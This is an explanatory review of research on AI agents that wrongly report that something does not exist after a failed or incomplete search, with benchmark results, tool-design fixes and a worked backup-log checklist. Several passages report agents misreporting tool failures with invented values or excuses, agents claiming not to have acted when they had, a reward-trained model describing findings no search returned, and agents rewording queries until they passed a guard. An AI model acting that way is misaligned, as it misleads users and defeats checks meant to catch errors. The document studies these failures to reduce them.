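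Larger collections need an indirect method. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at JPMorgan Chase. A model lists the topics an answer covers, writes new queries about topics that might be missing, and checks whether the results add anything. On a collection of COVID-19 research, 48% of the relevant documents this method found were outside the top 500 results of an ordinary keyword search. But the method found only 22% of all the relevant documents, so an audit like this can set a minimum for the hidden share but not a maximum. The company should therefore calculate the false share for a range of weights. With half the tasks absent, a hidden share between 1% and 20% gives a false share between about 3% and 13%.

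### What existing tests leave out

Several benchmarks already ask questions that an agent should decline to answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three commercial systems 1,000 factual questions, each with one web document to answer from. For 18 questions, the document turned out to lack the answer, and these served as "knowledge-gap canaries". The researchers counted any answer to a canary as a violation, even a correct one, because the system must have drawn on the model's memory. Violation rates were 17% for CustomGPT.ai, 22% for OpenAI's system and 98% for Google's. The researchers disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai, and they published their logs.

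Canaries test whether a system invents an answer when it should decline. In the same data, CustomGPT.ai's system made the opposite error 289 times, declining to answer when the documents contained the answer. That was about 10% of such trials. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources. An agent that treats an empty search as proof of absence would have wrongly concluded in those cases that the answer didn't exist, although this system only declined to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0 whether or not the documents contain the answer, so the scoring hardly penalizes this error.

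*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 889 questions written to have no proper answer, instead of deleting anything. Each question contains a false premise, lacks necessary details or asks for something nobody knows. An agent passes only if it gives the right reason for not answering, and the best of ten models did so on 42.9% of the questions. The benchmark has no answerable versions of these questions, so it can't measure how often an agent wrongly declares that something doesn't exist. When the researchers marked the point at which an agent had enough evidence to decline, they didn't count repeated failed searches. That rule is sensible for Wikipedia, where a search can't settle whether a fact exists, but it would be too strict for a complete ticket table, which an agent could search in full.

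*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version in which one change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, should make it refuse or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. For tasks that change something, the researchers check the tool log as well as the agent's reply, which exposes agents that act and then claim they didn't. But the benchmark scores decisions to act or abstain, not whether a search was thorough enough to justify concluding that something does not exist.

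### What could distort the result

Planted records may not resemble real ones. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Facts that are easy to remove cleanly may be unusual. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reading a whole table to find real tickets, then swapping those in and out. The questions need to be realistic too. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when models decline to answer, normally puts a short scenario before each question. Removing the scenario for ten models raised the rate of correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, so bare test questions can make models look more careful than they are.

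Table size can also affect the error rate. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged their collections from a tenth of the documents to the full set, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for one OpenAI model and from 84% to 53% for the other. A test on 500 tickets could therefore badly underestimate the error rate on 10,000.

A designer who thinks mainly of synonyms will hide tickets behind synonyms and never test for blank fields or capped results. Flynt acknowledges a related weakness in GroundEval, which drafts its list of required checks from an observed run. If that run never accessed a relevant system, a human reviewer has to notice the omission. One way to rely less on the designer's imagination is to collect queries from several other agents in a pilot and classify a ticket as hidden if most of those queries miss it. The company must then use the same rule to estimate how common hidden records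 are in its own work.

Simulated tools can make an agent look safer than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a simulator bases its responses on a tool's documentation, which never warns that the tool will silently discard a filter. AGENTABSTAIN's tools are simulated and always return the same output for the same input, though some of its tasks include deliberate tool failures. The three-version test should run on a copy of the real software where possible. Otherwise, the evaluator can program the simulator to reproduce recorded failures, such as the people-search service returning zero results for "vice_president".

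Models that grade answers make mistakes, and even small error rates matter when real errors are rare. If a grader misread 2% of the agent's other answers as "no", the false share in the deployment example would rise from 5% to about 7%. In HopRefusalBench, the grading model agreed with people on 75 of 86 labels, a rate that would be far too low for this purpose. The three graders that do Rosario and colleagues used, each from a different company, were unanimous 98.9% of the time, but graders can agree and still be wrong. Their trial runs also showed that a program for recognizing refusals was failing silently, and its fallback would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. The three-version test relies less on a grader, since the version determines whether a "no" is true. People could check every answer classified as "no" and a sample of the rest.

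### How many tasks are enough

With 18 canaries, Do Rosario and colleagues could distinguish Google's system from the other two, but not those two from each other. Those two systems had violations on 3 and 4 of the 18 questions. Each system was asked every question three times, giving 54 trials per system, but repeating a question mainly shows how consistent a system is and adds little about other questions.

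In the worked example, the weakest figure is the 2 false answers in 100 easy tasks. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Easy tasks make up 45% of the deployment, so because of this uncertainty alone, the share of false conclusions could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Even if the agent had made no mistakes on the easy tasks, the true rate could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore run several hundred easy tasks, even though the hidden ones produce more failures to study.

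## Tool changes that make a failed search visible

In SilentProbe, silent failures on the department filter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89 when Li and colleagues listed its accepted values in the schema, with no other change. On the email status and seniority filters, whose descriptions already listed the values, silent failures fell from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176.

### What a list of accepted values does

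Listing the accepted values in the schema guides the model, which no longer has to guess that "hr" is the word for human resources. The list also lets a validator, a program that checks each request against the schema, reject any other value and return the accepted ones. In this experiment, nearly all the benefit came from guiding the models, since they wrote an unlisted value in only 3 of 395 calls. The validator helps when a model does write an unlisted value, but it may not check the whole request. When Li and colleagues sent five services a filter that wasn't in their schemas, one rejected the request and four ignored the filter and returned normal results.

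The list also put "cpo" in the schema, and after that no model searched for "used" when asked for certified pre-owned cars.

The 0 of 89 result counts only silent failures, and a search can be wrong without failing silently. None of the department values known to work covers engineers, so a model that has to choose from the list might search for "it" or "product" and get real people, most of whom aren't engineers. The test would not count that as a silent failure. An incomplete list can also block values that work. If the car vendor had copied "used or new" into its schema, a validator would have started rejecting "cpo", which had worked until then.

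A valid value can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned requests into calendar commands. Every command was valid, whether software forced the output to fit a schema or the model got the format only as an instruction. But only 48.0% of the commands were correct when software forced the format, 43.5 percentage points lower than with the instruction alone.

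Tool developers can also hide filters that a task doesn't need. When Li and colleagues showed the models all of a tool's roughly twenty parameters, the models filled in 5.4 on average for a task that needed three. Two models filled in a parameter they couldn't know, such as a marker for the next page of results, in every call, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field. Each unnecessary filter can exclude records the agent wants. The researchers cut the tool to three parameters to keep their experiment clean, so they didn't measure how much hiding filters would reduce false conclusions that something doesn't exist.

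### Stating how much the tool searched

Even a correct query can miss a record if the tool reads only part of the data. Jeffries (2026) studied this problem in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, using a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York, which holds 17,807 documents. One of the assistant's tools searched a document for a word but read no more than the first million characters. When it found nothing, its output still included "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than the limit, and Jeffries found words in seven of them that appeared only after the cutoff.

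Jeffries gave three models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same search results in the old wording and in a corrected wording. The corrected wording labelled the searched part "SEARCHED PORTION" and gave the limit and the full length. The models made an unsupported claim in all 120 answers with the old wording and in 9 of 120 with the corrected wording.

A similar change worked for lists that the tool had cut short. In one case, the archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the tool returned 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". The corrected output began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents". Across eight such cases, unsupported claims about the archive fell from 74 of 120 answers to none.

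The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the facts alone. The old message for a failed word search also allowed the agent to tell the user that the word wasn't in the transcript, and the new one told it not to. With the old message, an agent that wrongly reported an absence was following the tool's instructions. The agents also had to answer from one result, without searching again, and Jeffries chose cases in which the old wording was misleading, so the figures don't estimate how often such errors occur.

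Having another model check the answer doesn't help if that model reads the same misleading output. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers about search coverage, result totals and estimated page numbers, and asked three models whether the tool output supported each one. The models accepted the false answers all 90 times with the old output wording and rejected them all 90 times with the new wording.

Developers can look for such wording in their own systems. Jeffries wrote a prompt that asks a coding agent to compare the text each tool returns with what the tool's code does. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, the coding agent found a tool that returned "not found" for messages outside the recent history it had searched. A maintainer has accepted Jeffries's correction.

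### Where to put the warning

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested several ways of revealing that a tool has left something out. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations match, but the search may show only one. An agent that cancels it without asking acts as if no other reservation exists. The researchers ran 16 such tasks on 36 earlier models and on three of the newest, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often the agent acted although two records matched.

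| What revealed the other record | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 93–100% |
| A limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| A note in the result that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| A count of two matches in the result | 54% | 0% |
| Both records in the result | 20% | 0% |

For the newest models, a warning worked much better in the result than in the tool's description. But it also kept them from acting in most runs where only one reservation existed, because the tool attached the warning whether or not there was a second one. A count of matches avoids this problem because it shows whether there is one match or two. A warning that a search may be incomplete has the same problem if it accompanies every result, because the agent can't use it to tell a thorough search from a poor one.

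Many lookup tools cap their results without indicating that more records might exist. The researchers had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools, some of them from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Of the tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits that cap their results, about two in five gave no such indication. MCP has no standard field for marking a tool's result as partial, so each developer has to choose a way to do it.

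### Reporting failure as failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested what agents report when a tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 tasks that asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. Their main analysis covers the 688 tasks in which the tool was described as returning the requested value. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. The researchers counted an answer as misreporting if the agent gave a value that the tool's result didn't support, or declined for an invented reason such as a privacy policy.

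The model misreported in 14.10% of the tasks, and the rate depended mainly on the status the tool returned. When the status was "error", the model never misreported. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", it misreported 45.3% of the time, often by passing the placeholder on as the answer. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% (7 of 86 tasks) for empty results.

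These results suggest that developers should convert silent failures into errors before they reach the model. Sethi and colleagues proposed this but didn't test it. A program can easily detect "[REDACTED]", but an empty result alone doesn't show whether the search failed.

Sethi and colleagues tested an instruction that made the model begin its answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". Misreporting fell from 14.10% to 0.87% (97 tasks to 6). Two prompts that told the model to check the result, but gave it no failure status to report, reduced the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%. The status line also helped when the researchers added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, misreporting fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the types of task kept aside for the final test.

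Every tool result in this benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly, and the experiment doesn't show how often the status line would make a model discard a good result. The instruction to write "FAILED" for any empty result is a bigger problem for absence conclusions. It makes sense for an account balance, because every existing account has one. But if an agent has correctly searched every support ticket for reports of data loss, an empty result is the answer, and labeling it a failure would be under-closure. Song's proposal to give an empty match and a lookup error separate statuses would avoid this.

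Studies of tool failure often don't separate inventing an answer after an empty search from reporting that the thing doesn't exist. Sethi and colleagues count both an invented balance and a missing value read as "none" as fabrication, so their 8.1% isn't the rate at which agents wrongly conclude that something doesn't exist. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave four older models empty or broken results from 12 simulated business tools and classed 56.6% of 396 responses as fabrication. In one published example, the model answered that no profile data was available for a certain user. It invented no data, but it treated a failed lookup as if it had shown that no data existed.

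A program can often catch an invented account balance by checking whether the number appears in the tool's output. But the same check would pass a mistaken "no transactions found", because that answer matches an empty result.

### Error messages that an agent can act on

An explicit error prevents an agent from mistaking a failed call for an empty result, but a badly worded one can stop it from completing the search. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. They found that 949 included instructions on what to do next, and about half of those instructions depended on information the server didn't have, such as whether the caller could open a terminal. Of 67 instructions for fixing login problems, 62 required a terminal command, a change of settings or a web page, so an agent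 that can only call the server's tools can't follow them.

Xu and Wu measured the effect by making a tool call fail partway through a task and varying the message. Five OpenAI models then tried to finish using only the task's tools. The table shows the models' average success rates for two kinds of failure.

| Message | Expired login | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 59% |
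| The cause alone | 82% | 5% |
| The cause and a developer's instruction | 45% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 88% |

For the expired login, the developer's instruction was to run a terminal command. For the rate limit, a cap on how often a program can call a service, it was "Wait before retrying." The terminal command reduced recovery most for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model tested. It recovered from an expired login in 75% of trials when the message gave only the cause, but in 6% when the message also contained the command. The agent had a login tool and had used it earlier in the conversation, but it usually left the problem to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally.

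Someone who can't change the server can filter its messages. When a small model deleted the instructions from messages about expired logins, average recovery rose from 45% to 82%. The same filter would do harm when the message is about a rate limit, because agents needed an instruction naming the call to repeat. The rate-limit results probably overstate how well retrying works, because the repeated call always succeeded immediately in the experiment.

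When the agent's own call contained the mistake, such as "40 gallons" where the tool required a number, the wording of the error message made almost no difference. This result is compatible with the advice from Li and colleagues to include the accepted values in error messages, because those values can give the agent information it doesn't have. An agent can see what is wrong with "40 gallons" by looking at its call, but it can't tell from a call for "information_security" that the vendor's word is "it".

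Xu and Wu measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether they drew false conclusions about what exists. An agent that stops and asks the user to log in hasn't finished the search, but at least the user knows that.

A tool can also explain an empty result that isn't an error. *SPARTA* (2026) does this while generating database questions. If a model's query returns nothing, software removes the query's conditions one at a time until some rows appear. It takes one of those rows, works out which condition had excluded it, and reports that condition to the model. Unlike Kaplan's program from the 1970s, this method can explain an empty result even when each condition matches some records on its own. In the support ticket example, it could report that the phrase "data loss" excluded a ticket in the "bug" category.

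The explanation shows which condition blocked the row, but not whether that condition was a mistake. In one published example, the model responded by lowering a salary threshold from 800,000 to 600,000. That is fine for someone who wants any question that has an answer, but if a user had asked whether anyone earns more than 800,000, the revised query would answer a different question.

### Letting a search tool report that it found nothing reliable

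Many search tools rank passages by relevance and return the best few, even if none is relevant. The agent never receives an empty result, so it can't tell from the number of results that the answer is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the irrelevant passages with a short notice that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. They tested this on 557 factual questions, using a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For one version of each question, they deleted the passages that contained the answer. Because they knew which version the agent had, they could show the notice exactly when the answer was missing.

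Across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the average share of "unknown" answers to these questions rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Both Qwen models answered "unknown" at least 90% of the time, but Claude Haiku did so for 80% of one set of questions and only 34% of the other.

With the notice, the share of "unknown" answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory instead, getting 39% of the questions right and about 43% wrong. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's question, raised their share of "unknown" answers to 17.3%. The notice might have more effect when these models search a company's tickets, which they can't remember from training, but the study used only public facts. Another model, Search-R1, almost never answered "unknown",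 and its reasoning often described findings that no search had returned. Its developers had trained it with a reward for correct answers, so it earned nothing for answering "unknown".

The researchers also compared different notices. These are the averages for the three models that responded:

| What the tool returned | "Unknown" answers |
|---|---|
| The usual passages | 24.4% |
| The usual passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
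| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, an explanation and advice on what to do | 92.5% |

The advice was to try a different query or answer "unknown". It helped Claude Haiku most, whose average rose from 57% with the explanation to 81% with the advice. Removing the irrelevant passages had a far larger effect than warning about them. An empty list was enough to prevent most invented answers from these models, but the experiment did not measure the error that empty results often cause, which is concluding that something does not exist. Its questions mostly asked for short facts, such as a name or a place, and the prompt offered "unknown" as the alternative. If the question had been whether any customer had reported data loss, "no" would have been an equally natural response to an empty list.

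An agent could take the notice "no reliable results" to mean that it should withhold judgment, or that it has searched the tickets and the answer is no. Chandradevan and colleagues didn't test questions about existence, so we can't tell from their study which interpretation agents would choose. If they chose the second, a notice that appeared by mistake would lead them to conclude that something doesn't exist when the tool had actually found it.

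Such mistakes would be common, because a real tool has to estimate whether its results are good. The researchers tried several automatic detectors with Qwen3-8B. A simple one, based on the search engine's relevance scores, showed the notice at least once for 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, and for 5% and 7% of the answerable ones. The most sensitive detector, which used a language model to judge each passage, showed the notice for 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions, but also for more than a quarter of the answerable ones. When Claude Haiku used this detector on the second set, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 54% to 45%.

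The value of a notice also depends on how often the information is missing. On the first set, the most sensitive detector showed a notice for 61% of the unanswerable questions and 28% of the answerable ones. If half of all questions were unanswerable, about 68% of the questions with a notice would be unanswerable. If only one in ten were unanswerable, as might be true of a well-stocked index, the figure would be about 19%. An agent that treated the notice as proof of absence would then be wrong about four times out of five, because the index would contain the answer.

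### When the tool can vouch for its coverage

A tool that has checked every record can report that its data are complete for the question, rather than only "no reliable results". Under the rule that Min and colleagues tested, that report would justify answering "no". But models don't always use such a statement. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gave six models small sets of facts and rules, and a list of the kinds of fact for which the record was complete. In one example, a service has passed its tests, but the record doesn't mention approval to deploy. If the record is complete for approvals, the service has none; otherwise, the answer is unknown.

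When the statement of completeness covered the missing fact, the share of correct "false" answers ranged from 4.5% for Llama 4 Scout to 99.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 62% and Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 57%. Both were right every time the statement didn't cover the missing fact, so their weakness was under-closure, meaning they often answered "unknown" even though the prompt had told them how to treat the gap.

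In another version, the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 22% of the cases where the complete record already justified a denial. These were artificial logic problems, and an agent might handle a plain sentence about support tickets better. Still, a developer whose tool has checked all 10,000 tickets shouldn't rely on the model to combine an empty list with a separate statement that the list is complete. The tool could instead return the conclusion and its scope, such as "none of the 10,000 tickets reports data loss".

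## Checks to run before reporting that nothing exists

Agents and the people using them often have to work with tools that nobody has improved. The eight steps below can catch many of the faults that lead an agent to conclude wrongly that something doesn't exist. The full sequence is a proposal, and most of the evidence for individual steps comes from tasks other than reporting absence.

1. Count the records before and after each condition in the filter.
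2. Confirm that the tool ran and returned everything it found.
3. Rerun the search without each condition in turn.
4. Search for a positive control through the same filter.
5. List the values a field takes before filtering on it.
6. Run a second search based on a different idea.
7. Read a random sample of the excluded records.
8. Report the conclusion together with its scope.

Suppose a company backs up eight servers every night, and a manager asks an agent whether any backup failed in March. The company's log holds 240,000 messages, each with a date, a service and a level such as "info" or "error". The agent searches for messages from March with the service "backup" and the level "error". It gets zero rows and drafts the answer "No backup failed in March."

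### Counting the rows

The agent counts the rows that remain as it adds each condition, using one quick query per count. Of the 240,000 messages, 80,000 are from March, 433 of those have the service "backup", and none of the 433 has the level "error". A misspelled service name would have reduced the count to zero at that condition. But counting doesn't reveal a condition that keeps some relevant records and drops others. Here, the count of 433 doesn't show whether any relevant messages are missing, and the final count would also be zero if the month had no failures.

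Dip and colleagues built a stricter version of this check into SilentGuard, software that tests the counts an agent receives. For each condition, it adds the number of rows that meet the condition to the number that don't. The sum should equal the count without that condition. In the example, 0 errors plus 433 other messages makes 433, so the level condition passes. If the database ignored the level condition, it would return 433 rows both times, and the sum would be 866.

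The check takes two extra queries per condition. In tests with seven open models and deliberately faulty counts, wrong answers fell from 74.0% of runs to 1.7% when SilentGuard withheld any count that failed the check. The agents mostly answered that they couldn't determine the count, rather than giving the correct number.

Blank values also make the sum too low, because a blank neither meets a condition nor fails it. Dip and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it helps an agent about to report an absence, because the shortfall equals the number of blank records its filter would drop. A value the database doesn't recognize, such as "vice_president", is a bigger problem because the check still passes. The value matches nobody and its opposite matches everybody, so the sum is correct.

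### Confirming that nothing was cut off

The log tool reported no error, and its limit is 1,000 rows, so it could have returned all 433. Checking the tool's limit is quick, but another limit can apply after the query runs. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that searches Chicago crime records, where the component that writes the answer receives only the first ten rows of a result.

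Some tools also skip records by default. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, a practitioner's guide to checking agents' searches, gives the example of ripgrep, a text-search program that normally skips hidden files, binary files and files that a project has marked to be ignored. Jeffries's experiments suggest that agents make far fewer unsupported claims when a tool reports how much it searched, but an agent can't check a limit that isn't reported anywhere.

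### Removing one condition at a time

The agent next repeats the search three times, leaving out a different condition each time:

| Condition removed | Rows | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| March | 3 | Backup errors from January and February |
| Service "backup" | 9,400 | Errors from all services in March |
| Level "error" | 433 | All messages from "backup" in March |

The three older errors are reassuring because they show that a failed backup can produce a message with the level "error". The date condition correctly excluded them. As the practitioner's guide points out, a record that reappears when a condition is removed doesn't prove that the filter was broken. The agent reads the 433 messages and finds no report of a problem, but it doesn't read the 9,400 errors, one of which is from a failed backup.

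Removing one condition at a time exposes a wrong condition only if someone reads the rows that come back. It also misses any record that two conditions each exclude. If an agent searches for the phrase "data loss" in the category "bug", a ticket that reads "my files are gone" in the category "incident" stays hidden when the agent removes either condition alone. Removing conditions in pairs would find the ticket, but a filter with ten conditions has 45 pairs.

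Li and colleagues recommend rerunning a search without its filter, but warn that an agent may report the unfiltered result as if it were filtered. In the example, the agent might tell the manager that three backups failed in March. To reduce this risk, SilentGuard accepts a count only from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run. It also hides counts that fail this check. Dip and colleagues tried a version that rejected those counts but left them visible, and 130 of its 266 wrong answers came from agents that kept changing the query until one passed. Without such software, an agent should at least record the search conditions next to every result.

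An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an empty result must be wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026), which describes a system for turning questions into database queries, treats an empty result as a sign of overly strict filters or wrongly joined tables, and tells the model to check data formats and try looser text matching. These checks are good for finding a fault, but an agent that loosens its filter until something appears may end up answering a different question.

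### Searching for something known to be there

The manager remembers restoring a file from server 8's backup of March 3, so that backup must have finished. The agent searches for the backup's completion message, keeping the conditions on March and "backup" but dropping the one on level, because a completion message isn't an error. The search returns zero rows, so the filter has failed this test, and the fault must lie in one of the two conditions the agent kept.

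A positive control takes one query, but someone has to know of a suitable record. It tests only the search conditions it uses, and only for records like the one it looks for. A control search for a backup of server 1, for example, would have found it and made the filter look sound. The practitioner's guide describes a real case in which an agent searched a chat workspace for an event, found nothing, and told its user that the event never happened. The agent had put a person's display name in a field that required an ID, and the service returned an empty result instead of an error. The agent had run a control search, but that search didn't use the ID field.

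*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), a paper about testing software that checks evidence, gives the general reason for using controls, which is that a report of finding nothing bad means something only if the detector has been shown to work. The practitioner's guide includes a small program for a collection of four records that accepts an empty result only if a search with the same date and channel conditions returns a known record. Li and colleagues used controls to find out how commercial services behave, but they didn't test whether agents that run controls draw fewer false conclusions.

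### Listing the values in a field

To find the fault, the agent lists every service that appears in the March messages. There are 14, including "backup" with 433 messages and "backup-agent" with 62. Server 8 runs newer software that uses the name "backup-agent". When the agent accepts both names, it gets 495 messages, one of which has the level "error". Server 8's backup failed on March 12, so the draft answer was false.

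One extra query to list the services before writing the filter would have prevented the mistake. Several systems that turn questions into database queries work this way. The agent in *PV-SQL* (2026) can look up how a database stores its values, for example that it abbreviates "California" to "CA", and makes at most five such lookups by default. *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) instructs the model to check a column's exact categories before filtering on it, at most once per column. These systems show that the step is practical, but they don't show how many false conclusions of absence it prevents.

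A list of values can be incomplete too. A tool in *DIVER* (2026) shows up to 20 of a column's distinct values along with the total number, so a model can tell when some are missing. Other tools in the system find the five most similar values or test for blanks. These tools don't help when staff have filed a record under a valid but wrong category, or when a service offers no way to list its values, as with the department filter in SilentProbe.

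### Looking for a different kind of evidence

The failure on March 12 answers the manager's question, but she will probably want to know whether there were others. Saying there were none would be another conclusion that something does not exist. The agent's earlier searches assumed that a failed backup writes an error message, so the agent now searches for the messages that successful backups write when they finish. Eight servers over 31 nights should have produced 248 completion messages, but the log holds 246. The two missing messages are from server 8 on March 12 and server 3 on March 20, when a backup started and then wrote nothing more.

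No rewording of the search for errors could have found the failure on March 20. The evidence for this step is indirect and comes mainly from cases where rewording failed. In SilentProbe, for example, agents tried one synonym after another and never recovered the records they wanted. A different idea can also mean looking in a different place. Flynt gives the example of an agent that searches only Jira, a task-tracking program, and then reports that nobody wrote an incident report.

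The second search takes only a query or two, but it needs information that didn't come from the first. The agent should get the number of servers from the company's inventory, because counting the servers in the log would miss any that had never sent a message.

### Sampling the rest or reading everything

The corrected filter excludes 79,505 of the March messages. The agent reads a random 300 of these and finds none about a backup. This makes it unlikely that the filter is missing a common kind of backup message, such as those from a busy service under a third name. But each excluded message had only a 0.4% chance of being sampled, so the agent still can't rule out one rare record.

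The alternative to filtering is to read everything. At five seconds per message, a person would need 111 hours to read the 80,000 messages from March, but only about 40 minutes to read the 495 about backups. It is often better to narrow the question to a set of records that someone can read in full.

*Beyond Corrected Memory* turns complete reading into a formal requirement. The paper's system checks the logs of AI agents for broken duties, such as failing to cancel an order after someone revoked its approval. To conclude that an agent never did what it was supposed to do, the system divides the log into pages and has a language model review each one. It then issues a certificate of absence only if the following are true:

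- The pages cover every event in the supplied log.
- Every page has a completed review that found nothing.
- The log contains the event that marks the deadline.

In the paper's worked example, a purchasing agent approves a supplier whose eligibility it had only assumed. The log has four events on one page. A review finds no later correction, so the system reports a violation. Changing the number of completed reviews from one to zero invalidates the certificate and changes the verdict to "undetermined".

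The paper acknowledges that even a complete review can't show that the log was complete, so the system requires separate evidence of what the log captured. If a ninth server had never been connected to the company's log, a certificate covering all 240,000 messages would contain no information about that server's backups.

The system judged 87.1% of 720 logs correctly, compared with 80.6% for a language model given the same duties to check. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the page rule contributes. After the researchers removed evidence from a set of logs, the system still answered "no violation" in 25 of the 76 cases that could no longer be decided. In a cost comparison, checking these fairly small logs cost an average of $0.0017 per log in model fees.

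### Stating what the search covered

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, separate three claims that people often run together. In the backup example, they would be:

- "My search returned no error." This needs only the search result.
- "The log contains no error." This needs a search that covered every relevant record in the log.
- "The log never received an error." This also needs evidence that nobody deleted one.

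To make the second claim, the agent has to know which sources feed the log, how long it keeps messages, and whether the search index includes all of them. Wu and colleagues' framework is theoretical and uses constructed cases, so it helps with wording but isn't evidence that careful wording changes what users believe.

The agent's draft was "No backup failed in March." After the checks, the agent can write, "Two of the 248 backups due in March have no completion message in the server log. Server 8's backup logged an error on March 12, and server 3's backup started on March 20 but logged nothing more. I didn't check whether the other 246 can be restored."

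Scoped wording is useful even when the agent has no time for further checks. "I found no messages marked 'error' from the service 'backup' in March" would have been true from the start, and a manager who knew about server 8's new software might have seen the gap at once. A vague hedge could follow any search, so it gives her nothing to act on. Li and colleagues object that hedging passes the problem to a user who knows less than the agent did. Under a useful rule in Song's method for specifying business agents, an agent that declines to answer must name the evidence it lacks.

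A warning can also go unheeded. The practitioner's guide describes a note that listed two unpublished drafts, about 16,000 words in total, for deletion as duplicates. The note included a warning that nobody had independently confirmed an earlier conclusion, but this didn't prompt anyone to look again. A later check of the files themselves saved the drafts.

### When the agent checks its own work

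An agent that assumes every backup message has the service "backup" may choose its control from server 1 and pass its own test. The checks that exposed the mistake in the example used information the agent hadn't supplied, namely the manager's memory, the values in the database and the inventory of servers. Asking a model to reconsider its answer adds no such information, and doing so helped only one of the three models that Min and colleagues tested.

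A good check can work badly when the agent runs it. Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run SilentGuard's test themselves. Wrong answers on faulty tasks fell from 70.2% to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly refused to answer. When software ran the test, the models were wrong on 0.5% of the faulty tasks and right on 98.1% of the others. The software must also be able to withhold a result. With only a warning, the seven open models were wrong in 70.1% of faulty runs. Also telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%.

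These results support using software for mechanical steps such as counting rows, rerunning queries and detecting limits. They don't show that software can choose a good control or devise a different search. SilentGuard also did worse on six kinds of fault that its designers added later. In tests of the software without a model, wrong answers on those faults fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

A separate model can check the wording. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that sees only a claim and the source material cited for it, so the agent's earlier reasoning can't influence it. The checker is instructed to reject words such as "never" if the source can't establish them. It should reject "No backup failed in March" if the cited source is a query for one service name. But it reads at most 12,000 characters of the source, taken from the beginning and end, so it can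 miss evidence in the middle of a longer source.

### When a quick check is enough

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much of people's time a false "no" would waste. Suppose 5% of an agent's "no" answers are false and a positive control catches half of them. The control prevents one false "no" in every 40 "no" answers. If running the control takes a minute, it is worthwhile whenever a false "no" would waste more than 40 minutes. Reading all 80,000 messages takes 111 hours. Even if that caught every remaining error, it would be worthwhile only if a false "no" would waste more than about 4,400 hours.

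If someone is looking for an old email they could easily ask for again, the agent probably only needs to count the rows and check for a limit. Before someone deletes files, tells a customer that a payment never arrived or reports that no safety incident occurred, the agent should also run a control and a second search. If the loss could be very large, it should read every relevant record or make a narrower claim.

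Checks also make an agent answer less often. Dip and colleagues estimated that if a quarter of tasks involved a silent fault, the open models would answer 90% of tasks without a guard, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Someone about to delete the only copy of a file should prefer the guarded agent, though someone browsing for ideas might not.
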